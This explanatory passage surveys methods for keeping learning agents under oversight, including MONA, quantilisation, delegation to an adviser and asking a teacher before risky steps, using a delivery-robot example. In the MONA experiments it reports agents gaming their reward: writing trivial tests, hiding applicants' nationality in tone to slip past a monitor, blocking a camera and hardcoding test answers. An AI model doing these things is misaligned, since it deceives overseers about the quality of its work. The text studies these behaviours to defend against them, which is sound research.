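In 2014 the researcher Paul Christiano described approval-directed agents. Such an agent takes whichever step its overseer would rate highest after thinking about it at length. The overseer, who may be the teacher, judges where the step will lead, so the agent doesn't need a long-term goal of its own. All four cautious teachers could train a robot this way, even the one with the rule, who could give every step towards the drop the lowest rating without calculating anything.

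Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, turned a similar idea into a training method. The name stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits a step with its own reward and with all the rewards that follow. MONA credits it with only two amounts:

score of a step = reward for that step + overseer's approval of it

The approval is the overseer's forecast of how much the step will help later, and it must not depend on what happens afterwards. The optimisation is myopic because later rewards don't affect the current step. The agent can still learn plans that take many steps, as long as the overseer sees how each step helps.

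The teacher who counts a fall as −300 expects, after the first step, another 11 points on the long route and 7.52 on the short one. The step subtracts 1 point, so the two turns score 10 and 6.52, and the robot takes the long route. A hundred trips along the edge without a fall would not change this, because the reward for reaching the dock never counts towards the turn at the fork.

Farquhar and colleagues designed MONA to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which several steps earn an undeserved reward only in combination. For example, a robot might turn a camera to the wall and then do something the camera would have caught. An ordinary learner credits turning the camera with the reward that comes later. With MONA, that step earns only the overseer's rating, and an overseer who sees no use for it will probably rate it low, even without guessing its purpose.

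### Simple tests, hidden nationalities and a blocked camera

In each of three experiments, the researchers trained one agent with MONA and another by ordinary reinforcement learning, and gave both the same feedback.

In a programming task, a language model wrote ten tests for a problem and then a program to solve it. A second model scored the tests for correctness but not for how much of the problem they covered, and the first model earned reward when its program passed them. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests. One might check only that an empty list gives zero, so a program that always returns zero would pass it. The MONA model earned less reward during training, but its programs did better on thorough tests that the researchers had held back.

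In another task, a model rewrote a loan application to remove the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it using only the rewritten text. In the invented data, nationality predicted the right decision every time, and cash flow did so 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality, but the ordinary agent learned to convey nationality through tone. It wrote that a Welsh applicant, whom it should accept, had a "very low debt-to-income ratio", but that an English applicant with identical finances, whom it should reject, had an "extremely low margin". The MONA agent reached roughly the best score possible without nationality, and swapping the nationalities did not affect its performance.

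In the last experiment, Camera Dropbox, an agent on a small grid earned 1 point for each box it pushed into a hole and lost 0.01 per step. A camera ended the attempt once it saw a box go in. The ordinary agent learned to block the camera with a box and then score twice, while the MONA agent pushed in one box as intended. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports results for a version with neural networks, taken from the original project's released data. The ordinary agent cheated in 91.5% of attempts and behaved as intended in 7.7%, while the MONA agent never cheated and behaved as intended in 99.9%.

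The programming result depends partly on the model that scored the tests. In Filan's (2025) interview, *David Lindner on Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval*, one of the researchers said he thought this model had also given higher scores to thorough tests, although its instructions mentioned only correctness. If it had scored correctness alone, trivial tests would have scored as well as thorough ones, and the outcome would have depended on which kind the agent wrote first. The grid gives better evidence on whether the agent's starting behaviour determines the outcome. *MONA three month later*, an update by the same researchers, reports that an agent that started out blocking the camera unlearned the habit under MONA.

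MONA does nothing about cheating within a single step. The programming agent still sometimes wrote programs that listed the expected answer to each test, which the researchers discouraged with a penalty for long programs. They argue that an overseer can catch such tricks more easily when the agent has only one step to hide them in, so designers should make each step small enough to judge.

### What the agent can no longer discover

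Suppose a storage room beside the long route has a far door that opens next to the dock. The teacher doesn't know about the door and thinks the room is a dead end. An ordinary learner that wandered through would credit the first step into the room with the quick arrival and take that route again. A MONA robot would keep avoiding the room, because the teacher's rating of that step stays low.

Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the drawback with a move by AlphaGo, the Go program that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Move 37 of the second game baffled top players, who later recognised it as brilliant. MONA would have made a move like this difficult or impossible to learn. Filan, who follows computer Go, thinks a strong professional might have approved of it after some thought, though a good amateur would not. People can often recognise a good idea they would never have had, so an agent that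 learns from approval may still surpass its overseer.

A theorem in the paper supports this. If the approval for each step equals the return an expert would get by taking over after that step, the MONA agent does at least as well as the expert. It improves on the expert one step at a time, so it misses any improvement that needs two surprising steps together, such as going into the storage room and then through the far door.

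Designers can let the agent count rewards a few steps ahead. In Camera Dropbox, this made up for inaccurate approval, but looking too far ahead brought the cheating back. Looking further ahead can also lower the agent's reward. In a small problem in the paper, an agent that looks one step ahead earns 91 and an agent that looks two steps ahead earns −91.

Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the systems of early 2025 because of this drawback and because developers could still notice and correct those systems' cheating. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) describes agents that still often write fixed answers to the tests of their work or tamper with the tests, sometimes after being told not to. MONA would not stop an agent from writing fixed answers in one step, but it could remove the reward for weakening a test several steps before taking it.

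Heath also tried to replace the ideal approval in Camera Dropbox with something closer to what a developer would have. Two small programs learned to predict whether a step would lead to the intended behaviour or to cheating, and the difference between their predictions served as the approval. The best agent never cheated, but it behaved as intended in only 11.9% of attempts. It had trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and Heath suggests that it was undertrained. An agent that fails this often has little chance to cheat, so the result is weak evidence about whether learned approval is safe.

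### When approval depends on results

The main objection is that approval must account for long-term results to be useful. If the teacher rates each step by how many deliveries it will lead to, the robot may earn approval for copying a master key, propping fire doors open, or anything else that speeds up deliveries. The teacher's long-term goal then shapes the robot's behaviour through the ratings, along with the goal's side effects.

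The mathematics partly supports the objection. For any set of ratings, some reward would lead an ordinary long-run learner to make the same choices. Without discounting, this reward is the rating of a step minus the best rating available at the next step. Farquhar and colleagues also prove that if the approval exactly equals the best return still obtainable, MONA produces the best policy under the original reward. Approval of this kind will therefore teach the agent to cheat if cheating earns the most reward.

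MONA has an advantage over ordinary training only when the teacher misses a problem. A teacher who sees the robot reach for the master key can disapprove under MONA, but could also have penalised copying keys under an ordinary reward. If the teacher doesn't notice the problem, ordinary training credits the step with everything it later makes possible, while MONA credits it only with the usefulness the teacher saw in it.

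Filan raised a version of the objection from the researcher Richard Ngo. In it, an AI system writes the first paragraph of a book, and the overseer imagines how the book will turn out. If the overseer correctly foresees a bestseller but misses that it will be propaganda for AI, the paragraph gets a high rating. Lindner accepted that such a policy could score best under MONA but thought training was unlikely to find it. The overseer would have to foresee the good result but miss the bad way of reaching it, and Lindner expected most overseers to see both or neither.

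Filan's counterexample was an agent that hands the work to another program or to a company. The overseer may reasonably predict that the company will make a profit, even if the overseer doesn't know how. Lindner agreed that designers must avoid approving plans because of such predictions, and said there was no general method for avoiding this.

In the loan task, the researchers showed that this kind of approval can easily fail. They had a fixed copy of a model decide on the loan from each rewritten application, and used the result as the approval. The agent again learned to hide nationality in its tone, because the fixed model responded to that signal. A prediction market could cause the same problem, since traders might spot the hidden nationality and bet on a high score without mentioning that it was undeserved.

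Farquhar and colleagues therefore rank types of approval by how much they depend on results. In the safest type, the teacher approves a step only if it would help the teacher finish the trip in person. A less restrictive type asks the teacher whether the step looks useful for the robot, and the researchers expect this to be the right choice in many cases. In the type that depends most on results, the teacher watches the whole trip and rates each step by the outcome, which amounts to ordinary reinforcement learning. The objection is strongest for this last type, and developers who want a more capable agent will be tempted to move toward it.

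### Quantilisation

A robot can also limit its risks by staying close to what the teacher does. Jessica Taylor proposed a way to do this called quantilisation. The robot estimates how often the teacher would make each choice, ranks the choices by its own estimate of their value, and picks at random from the best-ranked fraction q of the teacher's choices, weighted by how often the teacher makes them.

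Suppose the teacher takes the short route on 1% of trips and the long route on 99%, and the robot draws from the best tenth. The robot ranks the short route first, so that tenth contains all of the teacher's short trips (1% of the total) and enough long trips to make up the other 9%. The chance of the short route is then

0.01 / 0.1 = 10%

If the robot ranked the long route first, it would never take the short one, so 10% is the maximum.

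| Robot draws from | Chance of taking the short route | Average return | Falls per 10,000 trips |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the teacher's choices | 1% | 10.03 | 3 |
| The best half | 2% | 10.05 | 6 |
| The best tenth | 10% | 10.25 | 30 |
| The best hundredth | 100% | 12.52 | 300 |

No choice can become more than 1/q times as likely as it was for the teacher. If q is a tenth, the average harm is therefore at most ten times the teacher's, even for kinds of harm that nobody wrote into the reward. If a faulty estimate put the value of the short route at a million, the robot would still take it only 10% of the time.

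In return, the robot gives up most of the possible gain: on average it earns 0.25 more than the long route, instead of the possible 2.52. When it is carrying the adrenaline injector, it takes the faster route on only one trip in ten, unless it knows that the teacher chooses differently in emergencies. It also never uses a new bridge that the teacher hasn't had a chance to cross.

The limit still lets the robot do up to ten times as much harm as the teacher, which may be too much. If on one trip in a thousand the teacher does something that could burn the building down, the robot may do it on one trip in a hundred. The limit applies to each random draw, so a robot that drew each of four steps separately could be up to 10,000 times as likely as the teacher to take a particular four-step route. Drawing the whole route at once is safer because the tenfold limit then applies to the whole route.

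Farquhar and colleagues note that both the fraction and the distribution are hard to set. If the teacher takes the short route on one trip in a thousand but the robot estimates one in a hundred, the robot takes it a hundred times as often as the teacher does. The robot would need to watch several thousand trips to estimate such a small share well.

### Letting the teacher choose

A robot in a new building faces two doors, one of which opens onto a drop. If it refuses any step that might be fatal, it never moves. If it tries a door to learn which one is safe, it has an even chance of falling. It can avoid both problems by letting someone who knows the building choose.

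In *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Vanessa Kosoy gives this strategy a mathematical guarantee. At any step, the agent can let an adviser choose the action and watch. The agent starts out knowing neither the environment nor the reward, but the adviser knows both, so each choice the adviser makes is evidence about what is dangerous and what is valuable.

The agent acts alone when it expects to lose little by doing so, and delegates otherwise. Kosoy proves that such an agent comes close to the best possible long-run result as its planning horizon grows. According to a reader's summary of the proof, the number of delegations over a horizon of t steps grows no faster than about t^(2/3). Leaving constants aside, that is about 100 delegations in a thousand steps (10%) and 10,000 in a million (1%).

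The proof needs assumptions that Kosoy acknowledges are unrealistically strong. The truth must be among the possibilities the agent considers. The adviser may make mistakes, but serious ones must be less likely than minor ones, and the adviser must become more reliable as the horizon lengthens. The adviser must also try as hard to avoid being manipulated or replaced by someone else as if the agent would do the worst possible thing afterwards.

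Kosoy also considers an adviser who has only beliefs about the environment. If the agent assumes that these beliefs are well calibrated, so that events the adviser thinks 8% likely happen about 8% of the time, it does as well as the beliefs allow. The pessimist's beliefs about the chance of a fall are not well calibrated, so a robot that trusted them would settle on the long route.

This agent defers to the adviser only until it has learned what the adviser knows, and then it acts on its own estimates. The robot in the off-switch game similarly stops waiting for permission once it is sure.

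Benjamin Plaut and colleagues studied agents that can ask a mentor for help when some mistakes are irreversible. They measure success by multiplying the chances of avoiding catastrophe at each decision, so small risks compound quickly. A robot with a 3% chance of falling on each trip has only about a 22% chance of completing 50 trips without a fall.

The paper first shows that, in general, an agent must either keep asking its mentor for help at a steady rate forever or face near-certain catastrophe. The agent can do better if what is safe in one situation is usually safe in similar ones, and if the mentor's way of choosing is simple enough that a standard algorithm could learn it in a setting where mistakes are harmless. Under those conditions, the agent's shortfall compared with the mentor and the share of decisions on which it asks for help both approach zero over time. However, the agent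 aims only to do about as well as the mentor, so a poor mentor makes for a weak guarantee. The guarantee also gives little protection when a tiny difference matters, as when a dry floor and a slightly wet one look almost the same.

### Asking before or after the step

*Parenting*, which also used the grid with the yellow tile, shows how much the timing of a question matters. In another test, an agent had to cross an island without walking into the water, which would end the attempt. The agent could show the teacher two moves before making either, and the teacher could choose one, accept both or reject both. The agent could also act first and ask the teacher to compare its moves afterwards. It then trained its policy directly to match the teacher's answers.

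The agent always asked the first time it met new surroundings. After f questions in those surroundings, it asked again with probability p^f. With p at 0.5, the chance halved after each question, while with p at 0.99 it fell by only 1% each time.

| Training method | Deaths before the agent learned the best policy | Questions before a step | Questions afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | about 2,300 | none | none |
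| Comparisons of past moves only | 47 | none | 51 |
| Asking first, p = 0.5 | 15 | 25 | 6 |
| Asking first, p = 0.99 | 0.6 | 49 | none |

Two of these methods used about 50 questions each, but the agent died 47 times on average when it asked after acting and less than once when it asked before acting. The simulated teacher always knew which moves were fatal and never made a mistake, so these figures are close to the best possible.

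An agent that only copies approved moves may be limited to those whose benefits its teacher can see. *Parenting* addresses this by showing the teacher longer and longer clips, so that the teacher sees an odd-looking move together with its benefits. In a garden where the teacher's own method watered about two plants per attempt, the agent came close to matching an ordinary learner, which watered more than five. But the paper proves that, with a perfect teacher, lengthening the clips is equivalent to a standard way of maximising long-run reward. If the teacher judges long clips by their results, the agent may again earn approval for tricks that the teacher doesn't notice.

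Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2022), in *How to Train Your Agent*, extended the method by letting the teacher give a reason. Besides choosing between two moves, the teacher could warn that at least one of them was fatal. After a warning, the agent asked about other moves it could have made from the same tile, which helped it learn where the danger was without going there.

On a modified island, an agent trained by *Parenting* died 0.07 times on average before it learned the best route. Warnings reduced this to 0.04, and the extra questions about other moves reduced it to 0.02. The full method needed about 26 questions before a step, the same as *Parenting*. With less frequent questions, it needed 24 and died 0.13 times on average.

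Eight people also used the full method to train a small wheeled robot on a copy of the island, each taking about five minutes. This suggests that answering is quick enough to be practical, at least on a tiny map. Kazantzidis and colleagues do not report how often people gave a wrong warning, which would matter more than how quickly they answered if the robot were near a real drop.

### Choosing between teachers

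A robot may have several teachers who disagree about the route. In *Conservative Bias in Multi-Teacher Learning*, Mesto and Cruz (2025) let learning agents choose among five simulated teachers on a grid. Each teacher had learned to reach the same goal under a different reward. The teacher they call conservative earned 5 for reaching the goal, while the most highly rewarded teacher earned 100. The agents chose the conservative teacher 93.16% of the time.

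The agents' caution probably comes from how they chose a teacher, rather than emerging by itself. They picked the one with the highest running total of past rewards. Mesto and Cruz argue that early attempts mostly fail, so a teacher with small penalties per step gets ahead, the agent consults that teacher more often, and the lead grows.

That explanation seems incomplete. The agents chose another teacher less than 5% of the time, even though it had an even smaller step penalty than the conservative teacher (0.01 compared with 0.05) and a larger reward for reaching the goal. The teachers also started from different tiles and explored at different rates during their own training, so something other than reward may have made the conservative teacher's advice more useful.

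The grid also contained nothing dangerous. "Conservative" described a set of reward numbers, so the experiment doesn't show that agents prefer teachers who avoid harm. If the scoring had been different, the same agents might have favoured a reckless teacher. A designer who wants the robot to follow the cautious teacher near the drop should specify that directly.

### When the teacher is wrong or away

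The methods need different things from the teacher, so they also fail in different ways:

| Method | What the teacher must provide | If the teacher is wrong | If the teacher is away |
|---|---|---|---|
| MONA | A rating of each step that doesn't depend on its results | The robot repeats the mistake, however its trips turn out | It follows the ratings it has learned, even after the building changes |
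| Quantilisation with q at a tenth | Enough trips to show how often the teacher takes each route | It may repeat a rare mistake up to ten times as often | It works from past trips but never takes a new route |
| Delegation | A choice whenever the robot is unsure, with few costly slips | It may watch the teacher make a fatal choice, or learn to make one itself | It has to wait or risk a guess |
| Asking before unfamiliar steps | A warning before any fatal step | A single wrong answer can be fatal | It has to stop wherever something is new |

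With MONA, the pessimist's error would keep the robot on the long route even after a thousand safe trips by other robots, unless the pessimist looked at the records and changed the ratings. An ordinary learner would correct the error by itself. But if the robot misjudges the danger, MONA and quantilisation limit the damage even if nobody notices the mistake.

Mesto and Cruz measured the effects of wrong and missing advice in a separate experiment, where the goal moved every ten attempts. Agents with a perfect teacher who was always available averaged a reward of 9.2. The average fell to −6.2 when the teacher was available only 20% of the time, and also when the teacher was always available but gave the worst possible advice 80% of the time. Agents with no teacher averaged about −16. The agents with a teacher obeyed any advice they received, so their only defence against a bad teacher was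 what they learned between consultations.

A robot that relies on asking also needs something safe to do while it waits. At the fork, it can stand still for an hour and lose only time. Halfway along the edge, standing still may be as dangerous as walking on, so the robot has to ask before it gets there.
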